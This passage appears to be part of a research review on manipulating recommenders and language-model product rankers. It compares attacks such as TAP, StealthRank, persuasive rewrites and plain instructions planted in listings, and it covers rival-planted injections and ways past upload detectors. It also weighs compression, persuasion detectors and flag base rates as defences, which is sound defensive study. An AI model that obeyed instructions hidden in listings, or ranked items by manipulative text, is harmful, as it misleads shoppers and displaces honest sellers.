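| Method | Access to the ranker | Gain, Llama-3.1-8B | Items moved to first place | Gain, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StealthRank, a string of tokens found with the model's weights | Weights | 0.031 | 10% | 0.034 |
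| One added persuasive passage | None | 0.053 | 7% | 0.053 |
| TAP, an added passage improved by repeated trials | Rankings | 0.179 | 24% | 0.096 |
| General rewrite in several styles at once | None | 0.125 | 22% | 0.082 |
| Added quotations | None | 0.105 | 15% | 0.071 |
| Added statistics | None | 0.090 | 10% | 0.048 |

TAP had the highest average gain, but 0.179 is only about 1.6 places in a list of ten. It uses a language model to write passages, tests them on the ranker and refines the best ones, which took about 74 rankings per item. A seller on a platform with personal recommendations would have trouble getting that much feedback, because they can't see other users' lists. A public shopping assistant is easier to test because the seller can ask it the same question repeatedly, though each new version of a listing must first reach the assistant's index.

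Access to the model's weights helped surprisingly little. StealthRank uses the weights to search for tokens that promote an item under one prompt, but Nimase and colleagues ranked the items with a different one. Ordinary rewrites by a model without access to the ranker did better under the same conditions. An attacker who knew both the prompt and the weights might do much better, but Nimase and colleagues did not test this.

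The choice of test made more difference to the results than many of the methods did. With StealthRank's own evaluation script, one set of its texts had an average gain of 0.25. When Nimase and colleagues ranked the same texts with their shared prompt, the gain fell to 0.05. The two tests differ in their prompts, in how they list the products and in whether they shuffle them, and it is unclear which difference matters most. Single figures from earlier studies of this kind therefore need to be read with caution, especially when they come from one prompt and one ranker.

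The benchmark's four language models are all small by current standards, and gains varied widely among them. The general rewrite gained 0.279 on Mistral-7B but 0.082 on GPT-4o-mini. The benchmark also omits the plain instructions that worked so well in Yin and colleagues' trials, so it can't show whether persuasion or instruction is stronger.

A higher rank after a rewrite doesn't prove that the ranking has become worse, because a clearer description may reveal a good match that the original concealed. Nimase and colleagues also scored the texts with a different kind of ranker, which compares one item at a time with the request. Adding quotations raised an item's rank on all four language models but lowered it on this ranker. This suggests that the quotations raise an item's rank on the language models without making it more relevant, but Nimase and colleagues note that only human judges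 could settle the question.

### Whether the text reaches the model

In both of these studies, the altered text was certain to appear among the candidates. In a real shop, the retriever must first select the item, and an edit made for the language model can make the item a worse match for the customer's request. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from the same research group as the ranker study, therefore tested attacks through a complete product search.

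Yin and colleagues used Amazon products and 200 customer queries for each of two retrievers, one based on matching words and one based on embeddings. The retriever selected ten products, and the language model Qwen3-8B reordered them, kept the first five, and recommended three. Yin and colleagues altered the product that ranked tenth after reordering, which would not normally reach the recommendation step.

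The table gives averages over the two retrievers. For the middle column, Yin and colleagues kept the attacked product among the ten candidates regardless of its new text.

| Method | Still retrieved | Recommended, retrieval held fixed | Recommended, full search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 59% | 44% | 15% |
| TAP | 88% | 57% | 40% |
| Text in the style of a review | 92% | 55% | 47% |
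| Text in the style of a reasoned argument | 95% | 50% | 54% |
| Three methods that use the model's weights | 71–77% | 1–2% | 1–2% |

Products with plain instructions lost the most because the added words have nothing to do with the product and weaken its match to the query. About two in five dropped out before the language model read them, and others entered the reordering step in a worse position.

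The reasoned argument did better in the full search than with retrieval held fixed. It repeats the customer's query several times, and the retriever scores it higher for that. This also limits how far the result applies to recommenders. A seller can guess common search queries and write for them, but a recommender that fills a home page has no query to repeat. The text would have to match what many users have bought or viewed, as with the hook items used against image encoders.

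In the table, methods using the model's weights almost never succeeded, even when retrieval could not remove the product. This suggests that retrieval is not the main reason they fail, although Yin and colleagues say that they mostly fail before they reach the generator. Retrieval explains much more of the failure of plain instructions.

The 15% success rate for plain instructions comes from a single, fairly small model. In the same group's trials with web passages, redefining relevance worked in 38% of lists on Qwen3-8B and 97% on Qwen3-32B. A larger model could therefore recommend more of the products that get through retrieval. But these retrievers let through only about 59% of the products, so no model could recommend more than that.

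The search also ignored ratings, reviews and sales. Yin and colleagues expect these to make a real shop harder to manipulate, which seems likely for an item with a long sales history but not for a cold item. Text written by a language model remains the more serious risk in these results, since it reached the final recommendation in 40% to 54% of cases and can look like ordinary copy. Detectors can learn to recognise it to some extent, but they also raise some false alarms.

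### Text that a rival plants

The retrieval results show that adding an instruction to a listing may harm that listing, so a rival could deliberately add one to a competitor's. Someone other than the brand's owner can add text to an item's record where several sellers contribute to one product page, or where the system reads customer reviews along with the description. If a plain instruction removed a competitor's product from the candidates as often as it did in Yin and colleagues' search, the rival would benefit without having to influence the language model's output.

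Training a model to resist prompt injection could add to the damage. If the model merely ignored the injected instruction, the product would keep the rank that its other content earned. If the model treated the instruction as a sign of dishonesty and marked the brand down, sellers would have good reason to keep such text out of their own listings, but rivals could easily suppress a competitor by planting it, because the text alone doesn't show who added it. This tactic would work better the more reliably the model penalized injected text.

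An owner can reduce this risk by recording who supplied each piece of text and by excluding a suspicious piece instead of penalising the whole item. Exclusion can still hurt the wrong seller if the system removes the entire description. It works best when the owner has kept an earlier description that the brand supplied, so the system can use that version to rank the item while someone investigates.

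Harming a rival with subtle wording seems harder. Nazary and colleagues also tried to push popular films down by making their descriptions less appealing. They succeeded in only 2 of 18 comparisons, and the larger drop was 0.15 of a place. In most of the other comparisons, the films rose. Their system is small and its results are erratic, but these results give an attacker little reason to prefer subtle wording to an obvious injection.

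### Assistants that read the open web

An assistant that searches the web has no upload stage, so it ranks items that the company running it never admitted to a collection. It may compare products from shops, manufacturers' pages and review sites whose owners have no contract with that company. The company has not checked the sellers' identities, can't freeze their pages after approval and can't close their accounts.

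There is some evidence that manipulation works in these conditions. Nimase and colleagues cite research from 2024 in which passages developed by repeated trials, as in TAP, also changed the product rankings of conversational search engines in public use. Results from those systems go out of date quickly because their operators can change the model, the prompt or the search index without notice.

The company still controls what the assistant reads and how much weight it gives each source. The company could limit product searches to shops that check their sellers, or look for claims that several independent sites confirm. But it is hard to establish that sites are independent when one seller can publish similar text on many of them. A shop's own assistant could avoid much of this problem by reading only the shop's catalogue, but customers could not use it to compare prices across shops.

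## What the harm is and who bears it

A top-N list has a fixed number of places, so an adversarial item that enters it pushes another item out. The sellers of the displaced items are harmed first. Their loss can last if the recommender learns from the clicks the adversarial item gets in its new position. The harm to users and to the recommender's owner depends on what the adversarial item is and what it replaces.

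### How many places one item can take

Liu and Larson's Amazon data cover 34,244 users, whose top-five lists have 171,220 places in total. An item can appear only once in each list, so its share of all the places is its HR@5 divided by five, which is at most 20%.

With the recommender DVBPR, the average cold item in the insider attack appeared in the top five for 72.11% of users (an HR@5 of 0.7211), so it filled 14.4% of all top-five places. In the expert attack, the average item had an HR@5 of 0.0646 and filled 1.3% of the places. With ordinary photographs, the average item filled 0.02%.

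Several adversarial items could fill far more places than one. Ten expert items with separate audiences would reach 65% of users and fill 12.9% of the places. Fifteen would reach 97%of users, and a sixteenth would have to share some of its audience with the others. Insider items can't have separate audiences, because each one reaches 72% of users. Six of them could in principle each keep that hit rate and together fill 87% of the places. A seventh would bring the total to 101%, so the items would have to displace each other.

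Overlap between audiences changes who bears the loss. Five expert items with separate audiences would each take one place from a different 6.5% of users, or about a third of users in total. If all five imitated the same jeans and appealed to the same people, 6.5% of users could lose their entire top five. The items take the same total number of places either way, but users can easily ignore one odd recommendation, whereas losing all five places leaves them without a useful list.

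The same calculation for short videos uses lists of 500. Against a model that uses a video's frames as well as its packaging, Wang and colleagues raised the average cold video's reach from 1.6% to 12.8% of an unrelated audience. One such video takes only about 0.03% of the top-500 places, but the data set has 1,000 cold videos. If all of them reached 12.8% of that audience, they would fill an average of 128 of each user's 500 places, compared with 16 at 1.6%. The real figure would probably be lower, because edited videos would compete with each other.

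### What ordinary items lost

To measure availability, Liu and Larson held out one item from each user's history and checked how often it reached that user's top five recommendations, with and without the attack on the cold item.

| HR@5 of the held-out items | No attack | Insider | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, AlexRank | 0.0187 | 0.0140 | 0.0188 |
| Amazon, VBPR | 0.0191 | 0.0190 | 0.0198 |
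| Amazon, DVBPR | 0.0195 | 0.0170 | 0.0192 |
| Tradesy, AlexRank | 0.0338 | 0.0284 | 0.0338 |
| Tradesy, VBPR | 0.0241 | 0.0224 | 0.0228 |
| Tradesy, DVBPR | 0.0234 | 0.0228 | 0.0232 |

On Amazon, a single insider item reduced the number of users who saw their held-out item in the top five by a quarter with AlexRank, from about 640 to 479, and by 13% with DVBPR. The expert attack did much less damage. It reduced the number by 1.5%, or about 10 users, with DVBPR and made almost no difference with AlexRank.

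The results for VBPR are less reliable. On Amazon, the hit rate of the held-out items seems to rise under the expert attack, from 0.0191 to 0.0198. But a held-out item can enter the top five only if the cold item leaves it, and the cold items with ordinary photographs were in the top five of only 0.17% of lists. The held-out item would have to have ranked sixth in about four out of ten of those lists to produce the reported gain. A small inconsistency in how the study measured the starting rate seems a more likely explanation.

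Liu and Larson conclude that their attacks damage integrity more than availability. Their figures support this, but partly because of how the experiment was designed. With DVBPR, the insider item entered about 24,660 more top-five lists than its ordinary version, while only 86 users lost their held-out item. Nearly all the other displaced items came from the 1,000 candidates that a personalised model had selected for each user. Some may have suited the user just as well, but there is no record of whether the user wanted them.

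The study also tested only one adversarial item at a time. Liu and Larson warn that several merchants could work together, or one merchant could use several fake profiles. The closest test of this is the earlier one in which every irrelevant web passage contained an instruction to the language model. That test used a different kind of ranker, but one model's ranking collapsed, which shows that harm to the whole list can be severe when many suppliers cheat.

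The effects can also reach items that nobody meant to promote or demote. *Poison-RAG* (2025) describes attacks that edit items' tags to push popular items down and obscure ones up. Most of the attacks did little to bring more obscure items into the recommendations, and moderately popular items could rise instead. Some edits applied across the catalogue even made popular items more prominent.

### From exposure to training data

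Once users see an adversarial item, some may click on it or buy it. The recommender records these interactions and learns from them the next time its owner trains it. The item is then no longer cold, and its interaction history can keep it near the top even after the owner removes the manipulated image.

This can happen in VBPR because it adds an adjustment learned from interactions, β_i, to the part of the score that comes from the image. In the example from the first section, the strongly edited photograph gave the cold item a score of 1.6 for user (2, 1), ahead of item A's 1.4. If the clicks it attracts lead the model to learn a β_i of 0.7, and the owner then restores the original photograph, the image part of the score falls back to 0.8 but the total is 1.5. The item stays in first place as long as item A's score doesn't change.

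Some recommenders, such as DVBPR, score an item only by its image, so restoring the original photograph removes the item's own advantage. But if the recommender's owner has retrained the encoder on the manipulated image and the clicks it received, the encoder may have learned to favour similar images. To undo the gain completely, the owner would have to discount those clicks, even though many came from real people who liked what they saw.

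#### Simulations

Simulations suggest that an early advantage can last, but that its strength depends heavily on the ranking rule. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026) simulated shoppers who received recommendations in repeated rounds. A brand of make-up remover wipes got slightly more exposure in the first two rounds, after which the recommender treated it normally. The gap in total likes between the boosted and unboosted versions kept widening after the boost ended. The test covers a single product, so it doesn't show how common the effect is.

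*Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure* (2026) compares several ranking rules. When the system ranked posts by popularity, the correlation between a post's early reactions and its later visibility reached 0.98 by the tenth time step, so its visibility was essentially settled in the first third of its life. Collaborative filtering, which relies on the tastes of similar users, produced no such correlation. An owner who ranks mainly by popularity is therefore more vulnerable to brief manipulation than one who uses collaborative filtering.

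In *CoSimRec*, Li, Shao and Lyu (2026) measured how much promotion by coordinated accounts affects what other users are recommended. In their simulation of 200 users and 1,000 items, coordinated accounts promoted 40 of the items over 30 rounds. After each round, the recommender updated its rankings and the other users responded to its recommendations. With popularity ranking on music data, the promoted items' share of the other users' top-ten places was 47 percentage points higher than in a matched run without the promotion. On film data the increase was 14 points, and with random ranking it was close to zero.

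These coordinated accounts are a form of profile injection, since they create the first interactions themselves. An adversarial item must get its first clicks from real users, which may be harder. If it does, the owner has more difficulty filtering out those clicks than clicks from fake accounts. Li and colleagues did not calibrate their simulated users against real behaviour, so the 47 points are not a forecast for any actual platform.

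#### Evidence from live systems

Platforms use the same loop deliberately to help new items. *Bypassing the Popularity Bias* (2024) reports on a live recommender with a booster that gives neglected items a minimum amount of exposure. On average, the booster supplied only about 40% of that minimum, and the main recommender provided the rest. The owner also trained the main recommender on data from the boosted items. This is consistent with a small boost leading to further exposure, although some of the items might have received part of that exposure anyway.

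Kwai, a short-video platform, tested a system that sends each new video to 200 selected users. *Creator-Side Recommender System* (2025) reports that the platform judged the system by how many videos later reached 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 exposures. An adversarial upload that did well with its first viewers could gain exposure through the same process.

The best evidence that a brief change in ranking can have lasting effects comes from a randomised experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies a 2022 campaign in which 28 celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers to go to bed. The platform added a small bonus to these videos' scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen group of users. It switched the bonus off for each user once one of the videos had appeared, so nobody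 received more than one boosted exposure, whereas an average user gets about 400 videos a day.

During the campaign week, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the treated group than in the control group. Eight weeks later it was still 3.6% higher. The share of gaming videos among recommended videos was 3.9% higher than in the control group, both during the campaign and over the following eight weeks, while the share of videos about books was 2.4% lower. These are relative changes, so gaming videos gained only about 0.15 percentage points of the whole feed.

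Luo and colleagues argue that the platform had been showing some users too little celebrity content to detect that they liked it. The boost produced new data, and the recommender changed its choices in response. Part of the shift may also have occurred because the treated users spent more time on the app at night, when people may watch different things. Celebrity videos gained only 0.6% in the weeks after the campaign, much less than gaming videos, which is a little surprising if the system had mainly detected a taste for celebrities.

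The experiment shows that a temporary change to a ranking score can alter recommendations for weeks. It doesn't show whether the boosted videos themselves kept a better rank, the result a merchant would care about. The platform also chose the videos and controlled the boost, so the campaign was not an attack.

### Unfair competition or poorer recommendations

Liu and Larson raise an argument for considering the harm to users less serious. People click on an adversarial item because it interests them, as they do with any other new item. If it keeps getting clicks and entering more lists, the main problem may be that it competes unfairly with other relevant items rather than that it is irrelevant.

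Luo and colleagues' experiment gives this argument some support. Users responded strongly to videos that the ranker would usually have left out, so a low rank did not mean nobody wanted them. A merchant's manipulated item could also be popular. But the platform had chosen professional clips by people with 100,000 to more than 10 million followers, while a merchant promotes whatever is profitable to sell. In the same experiment, people stayed up later after a campaign that told them to sleep, so use and benefit can differ.

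Clicks can limit the harm only after the adversarial item has taken a place among the recommendations. On that platform, every recommended video starts playing automatically, and the average user watches about 120 of the 400 for at least five seconds. The rest still take up places, so an adversarial item that most people skip deprives another creator of a chance to reach each person who skips it.

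The held-out items in Liu and Larson's study allow a more direct test because users had chosen them. A lower hit rate on these items means the recommender has become worse at finding things users want. The argument fails for the insider attack with AlexRank, which removed a quarter of these hits. It is stronger for a single expert item, which removed at most 1.5% of them on Amazon, excluding the doubtful VBPR figures. For one outsider with one product, unfair competition does seem to be the larger problem.

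Wang and colleagues' results make the argument less convincing for videos. Most of the gain from their edits did not depend on who might enjoy the video. This was also true for the model that uses frames, where videos rose by 24.6 percentile points outside the target audiences.

Neither study measured clicks on the manipulated items. To settle the question, a platform would have to show the adversarial and cooperative versions to comparable groups of users and compare how many people clicked, bought the product and later returned it.

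### The owner

The owner of a recommender system may lose nothing at first. If a customer buys the promoted shoes instead of another pair at the same price, the shop earns the same commission. The owner therefore has less reason than the displaced sellers to look for manipulation, although only the owner has the data to find it.

Advertising is more directly at risk. Many platforms charge for prominent placement, and a merchant who can get it with an edited photograph has less reason to pay. Merchants who do pay get less for their money if adversarial items push their products further down the page.

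In the long run, an owner depends on users coming back. The short-video platform in Luo and colleagues' study earns money from advertisements and from commissions on sales and gifts to live-streamers, all of which depend on how much people use the app. Poor recommendations could gradually reduce that use, but the owner would have trouble tracing the decline to a few photographs. Liu warns that malicious parties who exploit outside data could severely harm users and owners, but he does not quantify the harm.

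The legal risk is greatest when the promoted item is itself illegal or dangerous, because very large platforms must assess how their recommenders spread such goods, as the Temu fine showed. A misleading photograph of safe, genuine shoes creates much less risk under the same rules.

### Honest sellers

Sellers of established products lose places in the visible list in proportion to how often their items appeared near the bottom of it. If the list shows five items, an adversarial item that enters at the top pushes out the fifth item but only moves the first to second place. One adversarial item will often make little difference to a product that already sells well.

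New sellers have fewer places in recommendation lists to lose, but each place matters more to them. In Liu and Larson's Amazon tests, an honest cold item (one with no interaction history) reached the top five of only 34 to 58 users. Platforms that reserve some places for new items have to divide them among many uploads. An adversarial item can take places that honest new items need to get their first clicks.

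*Incentivizing High Quality Entrants When Creators Are Strategic* (2025) presents a theoretical model in which a lack of early exposure can reinforce itself. New creators who expect little exposure put less effort into their work. The platform then concludes that newcomers' work is generally poor and gives them even less exposure. The model does not include adversarial items, but these would make the problem worse if they took up the limited exposure that the platform sets aside for newcomers.

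Honest sellers and creators may also feel pressure to copy the manipulation. If a caption full of popular words raises most videos in the rankings, a creator who leaves it out falls behind those who use it. Once everyone has added one, much of the advantage disappears, but every creator has spent time on the edit and viewers see more cluttered covers. Some defences also lower the rank of honest edits.

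### Users

For most users, the harm is usually a less suitable recommendation in one place, which they can scroll past. Someone who buys a genuine pair of shoes may be happy with them, even if the photograph gave the seller an unfair advantage over other sellers.

The harm is much greater when the item is fraudulent or unsafe, because the ranking determines how many people see it. Suppose a faulty charger has the same hit rates as the average cold item in the Amazon tests with DVBPR, and 1% of the people who see it in their top five buy it. An ordinary photograph would then lead to less than one sale on average, the expert attack to about 22 and the insider attack to about 247.

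Adversarial promotion also suits dishonest sellers because it works before an item has any reviews. An honest merchant wants repeat customers and has a reputation to protect. Someone selling a dangerous charger, or taking payment for goods that don't exist, needs only enough early sales to make a profit before complaints lead the platform to remove the listing. Removal protects other shoppers but doesn't help those who have already paid.

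### Laboratory results and real cases

The figures for manipulated images and videos come from laboratory tests. Liu and Larson used data from Amazon and Tradesy but did not upload anything to either site, and Wang and colleagues state that their experiments did not involve any live platform. Wang and colleagues also say that creators already make such edits by hand, but they don't document any creator who did so to mislead a recommender, or how much exposure one gained.

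The 2026 Temu decision is a real case involving recommenders and dangerous goods, but it did not concern manipulated content. Research on conversational search engines in 2024 showed that content manipulation can work on public services, but this was a researchers' test rather than a seller's campaign.

Manipulation with fake behaviour has a longer record on real platforms. In *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems* (2017), Yang, Gong and Cai reported successful attacks on YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn. They used scripts to visit a target item together with other items, so that the recommender would treat the items as related. With one ordinary computer, they promoted 20 YouTube videos within three weeks. On average, each appeared beside more than 200 other videos, which had over 600,000 views in total.

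This attack is profile injection, as are fake reviews and fake song streams, because they imitate interest from users and leave the item's content unchanged. Amazon blocked hundreds of millions of suspected fake reviews in 2025, which shows that many people will try to deceive a platform when they expect to profit from it, but fake reviews are not evidence of how many sellers manipulate their photographs.

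These studies document no seller manipulating content, but that is weak evidence that the practice is rare, since customers and displaced sellers are unlikely to notice and report it.

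## Checking and cleaning items at upload

The owner of a collection can try to remove a manipulation from an upload before the ranker reads it, or detect the manipulation and keep the item out. Cleaning has to cover every upload, because the owner doesn't know which ones are adversarial. Detection leaves most items unchanged, but a false positive harms the seller whose item is kept out.

### Compressing images

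Liu and Larson tested two ways of cleaning product photographs. They applied JPEG compression at five levels, from 90% down to 10%, and separately reduced the colour depth. An ordinary image stores each colour value in 8 bits, which allows 256 shades, and they tested six lower depths, from 7 bits (128 shades) down to 2 bits (4 shades). They tried all eleven settings on 100 adversarial items, and counted a setting as successful only if it brought the items' average HR@5 down to that of cooperative items or lower.

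The table shows the data sets on which at least one setting succeeded.

| | Insider attack | Expert attack |
|---|---|---|
| AlexRank | Neither | Amazon |
| VBPR | Neither | Amazon and Tradesy |
| DVBPR | Tradesy | Amazon and Tradesy |

In five of six cases, the insider attack survived every setting. The expert attack was easier to stop. Its one apparent survival, against AlexRank on Tradesy, means little because the attack had already failed there without any defence. However, Liu and Larson point out that when compression did stop an attack, it did not consistently do so at mild settings, as an effective defence would.

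Mild settings probably fail because they leave the shades too close together. The attacks could move each colour value by up to 32 steps out of 255. With 4 bits, neighbouring shades are 17 steps apart, so a full-sized change still moves a value by one or two shades. With 3 bits, they are about 36 steps apart, and a change of 32 still pushes most values into the next shade. Rounding would cancel most of the changes only with 2 bits, where the shades are 85 steps apart, but this would leave the photograph with just 64 possible colours.

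The same settings would also ruin legitimate photographs. Liu and Larson expect an image reduced to 2 or 3 bits, or to a tenth of its original size, to contain little or no information about the item. An owner could give the compressed copy to the encoder and still show shoppers the original, but the ranker would have trouble distinguishing legitimate cold items from each other. Liu and Larson do not measure how quickly recommendations get worse as compression increases.

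Their standard for success also counts partial protection as failure. With DVBPR on Amazon, a setting that cut the insider attack's HR@5 from 0.70 to 0.01 would fail, even though it would keep the item out of the top five for about 23,800 users. Mild compression may therefore be more useful than the table suggests.

### Why video processing worked better

Wang and colleagues' simulated video platform cut a pixel attack's reach to 0.6%, which Liu and Larson would have counted as a success. The two studies used different encoders and processing, and may also differ in what the attacker prepared for.

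Wang and colleagues used SigLIP, while Liu and Larson's recommenders used AlexNet and another old image network. The insider attack on AlexRank, which uses AlexNet's features, kept about 95% of its effect with an ε of only 4, so even a small remnant of the perturbation may be enough to promote an item. The attack on DVBPR needed much larger perturbations, and DVBPR was the only recommender for which any setting stopped the insider attack.

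Liu and Larson also applied one operation at a time, and both operations leave the picture's size and framing unchanged. The video platform combines two kinds of compression with rescaling and cropping, which disturb the pattern the attacker calculated. Its JPEG settings (quality 60 to 90) are fairly mild, so the other steps probably cause much of the effect, but Wang and colleagues report results only for the whole chain.

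The 0.6% figure may apply only to attackers who don't expect their files to change. Liu and Larson's program did not account for compression when it made its images, and Wang and colleagues do not say whether their pixel attack allowed for the processing. Their packaging attack did, and an attacker could search for a perturbation in the same way.

A shop could cheaply copy part of this chain by resizing, slightly cropping and recompressing the version of each photograph that the encoder reads. That would probably stop careless attackers. The shop would first need to check how these changes affect legitimate items with little or no interaction history, because a crop suited to phone screens could remove the sleeves from a photograph of a coat.

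None of this processing removes a caption or a second product, which are meant to be visible. For captions, Wang and colleagues tried software that finds the text on a cover and blurs it before the encoder processes the image. In a test on 100 videos, this reduced the average gain from their packaging attack only from 33.2 to 29.6 percentile points, because the title and hashtags still promoted the video. The blurring did little harm to the ranking of cold videos.

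### Detecting altered photographs

*Securing Visually-Aware Recommender Systems* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combines cleaning with detection. (This is a different group from the Yin and colleagues who studied injected instructions.) The system has two neural networks that are trained together. The first learns to reconstruct a clean photograph from an attacked one. Standard perturbations are local, so this network includes a transformer that relates each part of the picture to the whole and can use the wider pattern to correct small disturbances.

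The second network is trained to keep its representations of reconstructed and clean images close together and those of adversarial images farther away. It can then flag an upload that resembles the adversarial examples. An owner can place both networks in front of an existing recommender without changing the recommender.

Yin and colleagues report that the system detects adversarial images with high accuracy on two sets of Amazon fashion data. They tested it with the recommender VBPR and perturbations made by the standard methods FGSM and PGD. But the attacker in these tests wanted to make recommendations worse in general, while a merchant wants to promote one item. The detector might also recognise the noise that Liu and Larson's attacks leave, but these tests do not establish that.

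A natural composite, such as a photograph of shoes beside popular jeans, contains no perturbation for such a system to find, so a perfect reconstruction would still show the jeans. Liu and Larson add that attacks are more likely to go unnoticed when a listing has several photographs, since a merchant can put the jeans in one and show the shoes alone in the rest.

### Detecting persuasive text

Fluent sales copy is also hard to tell from an honest listing. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *SCI-Defense*, look for signs that a text is arguing with the ranker instead of informing a buyer. Their detector asks a language model to score each listing from 0 to 1 on five persuasive devices:

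- appeals to authority, such as stacked endorsements
- social proof, such as a claim that everyone is switching to the product
- urgency or scarcity
- attacks on competing products
- a guided story that ends in a verdict for the product

The instructions include honest uses that should score low, such as a plain star rating. If m is the highest of the five scores, the listing's overall score is

S = max(weighted average of the five scores, b(m))

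where b(m) = 0.5 + 0.6 × (m − 0.65) if m is at least 0.65, and 0 otherwise. The detector flags a listing when S reaches 0.55. The language model scores in tenths, so a listing whose strongest device scores 0.7 gets a b(m) of 0.53 and usually passes, while one at 0.8 gets 0.59 and the detector flags it. One forceful device is therefore enough. Two simpler checks look for unnatural strings of words and for text that claims to be relevant to everything.

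Yu and colleagues tested the detector on attacks that another program had rewritten up to five times to reach first place in a list of about ten. Some attacks were reasoned arguments and others imitated customer reviews.

| | Arguments caught | Fake reviews caught | Honest texts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon products | 97.5% | 100% | 1.4% |
| Web passages | 50.0% | 77.1% | 0.4% |
| Both together | 89.6% | 96.2% | 1.2% |

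The Amazon results are more relevant to a shop, and they are very good. However, GPT-4o-mini wrote the attacks, ranked the products and judged the texts, so it may have recognised its own style. A larger model judged 98.9% of 720 sampled texts the same way, but it comes from the same family.

The attacks were also much longer than honest texts, with a median of 4,444 characters compared with 1,240. A filter that measured only length caught 87% of the arguments and 80% of the fake reviews, with about as many false alarms as the full detector. Yu and colleagues then shortened the attacks to the length of honest texts. The length filter became useless, and the full detector stopped very few of the shortened attacks that succeeded. But shortening the attacks also weakened them. They reached the top three in 17.5% to 19% of cases, down from 51%.

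Other kinds of text give a better idea of what the detector misses.

| Text added to a listing or used to rewrite it | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Claims of expert authority, or fake popularity | 100% |
| Invented quotations | 70% |
| StealthRank's optimised strings | 22% |
| Invented citations | 13% |
| Added statistics | 3% |
| A list of every possible use and user | 1% |
| Legitimate changes of style | 1.7% |

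The list of uses is the most awkward case because it contains no persuasion, yet it improved the product's rank for 17.5% of queries. To catch it, an owner would have to check whether the product suits all those uses, which requires knowledge of the product beyond its description.

#### Rewriting every listing

Instead of trying to detect attacks, a collection's owner could have a language model paraphrase every description in neutral terms, or cut each one to 500 characters. Yu and colleagues compared both methods with their detector on 240 attacks, 105 of which had moved a product into the top three.

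| | Successful attacks blocked | Honest listings altered or demoted | Honest items pushed out of the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | 98 of 105 | 100% | 4.0% |
| Cutting to 500 characters | 104 of 105 | 100% | 4.5% |
| Detector | 104 of 105 | 1.6% | 0.6% |

The detector is clearly better here, but it finds forceful arguments like these most easily. Of 51 successful attacks that used subtler rewriting, paraphrasing blocked 35 and the detector blocked 10. Paraphrasing also removed 30 of 44 listings that had reached the top three through legitimate improvements in style, while the detector removed none. An owner who paraphrases every listing therefore takes away much of what honest sellers gain by writing clearly.

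#### A judge with a fixed share of false alarms

Nimase and colleagues tested a simpler detector in their benchmark. They asked the language model Qwen2.5-14B whether any part of a description seems written to sway a ranker instead of to help shoppers, and used the probability of a "Yes" answer as a score. They set the threshold so that the model wrongly flags 6% of original descriptions, the same rate as a keyword filter with a fixed list of 24 words and 54 phrases, such as "top choice".

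The judge tended to score edited descriptions higher than originals for every method that promoted items effectively. But at the 6% threshold, it missed enough edits that TAP (which improves a passage by repeated trials) and several of the strong rewrites kept most of their gain. The keyword filter caught different methods, so using both would catch more attacks, though probably with more false alarms.

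A detector can separate attacks from honest listings well on average and still miss most attacks at a strict threshold. In Yu and colleagues' tests, a listing with invented citations scored higher than an honest one in 95% of random pairs, but only 13% of the listings with invented citations exceeded the threshold.

### Attackers who know the detector

An attacker who knows how a detector works can make passing it part of the search. For a photograph, the insider's objective might become

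maximise over δ: sum over all users u of s(u, x + δ) − c × D(x + δ)

where D is the detector's suspicion and c sets how much the attacker cares about it. The program then looks for a perturbation that raises the ranking score without raising the detector's. Liu and Larson expect an upload filter to work against their perturbations if the owner knows the exact attack and its settings, but warn that an attacker who knows the filter could change the objective to get past it. They cite earlier research in which Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial images.

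A detector can still be worth having when attackers know how it works, because they may have to give up some promotion to pass it. Measuring how much they give up requires tests in which the attacker adapts to the detector. Yu and colleagues did not run a full test of this kind, and their scoring rule suggests one way around the detector. A listing that scores 0.5 on all five devices gets an S of 0.5 and passes, however many kinds of persuasion it combines.

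Secrecy helps only for a while, because sellers learn something each time an owner rejects or demotes a listing. It also conflicts with fairness to honest sellers. Yu and colleagues' system records which check raised each flag and the scores for each device, so that a seller can understand the decision and appeal. A dishonest seller could use the same explanation to work out which sentence to soften.

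Owners could instead penalise every visible edit, but this punishes honest creators. When Wang and colleagues trained one video recommender to avoid any rise in score after an edit, it learned to penalise all visible edits. The attack then lowered a video's rank, but videos whose creators had only repeated their own title on the cover also fell, by 39.6 percentile points among people who had commented on the video.

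### How many flags are right

When adversarial items are rare, even a detector with a low false-alarm rate can flag mostly honest items. If 0.1% of one million uploads are adversarial, a detector that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of honest items will flag 950 adversarial items and 9,990 honest ones.

| | Uploads | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 1,000 | 950 | 50 |
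| Honest | 999,000 | 9,990 | 989,010 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,940 | 989,060 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 flags, or 8.7%, are correct. If the owner automatically demoted every flagged item, they would demote more than ten honest items for each adversarial one. Demotion may also keep a cold item from getting the clicks that would show that people like it.

The share of correct flags is

πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

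where π is the share of uploads that are adversarial, r the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of honest items it wrongly flags. With the same detector, about half the flags would be right if 1% of uploads were adversarial, and fewer than one in a hundred if 0.01% were. Nobody has a reliable figure for π on a real platform, so an owner can't know in advance how far to trust a flag.

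The rates from Yu and colleagues' Amazon tests give a similar result. If 0.1% of uploads were adversarial, their detector would catch nearly all of them, but only about 6.6% of its flags would be correct because its false-alarm rate is 1.4%. At the 6% false-alarm rate that Nimase and colleagues used, fewer than 2% of flags would be correct, even if the judge caught every adversarial item.

Flags are therefore better used to select items for review than to punish sellers. In the example, reviewers would have to examine only about 1.1% of uploads. They could start with flagged items that already reach many users, since an adversarial item that nobody sees does little harm. They would still struggle with natural composites.

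A second detector could reduce the work. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 902 adversarial and 100 honest items would fail both checks, and 90% of the remaining flags would be correct. In practice the mistakes would overlap, because both detectors are likely to flag an unusual but honest listing.

### Freezing images after the first interactions

Liu and Larson suggest freezing an item's images once people begin to interact with it, which requires no detector and raises no false alarms. Established items are worth protecting because, in VBPR, a manipulated photograph might need to add only a little to the score of an item with a strong history to lift it from eighth place to first.

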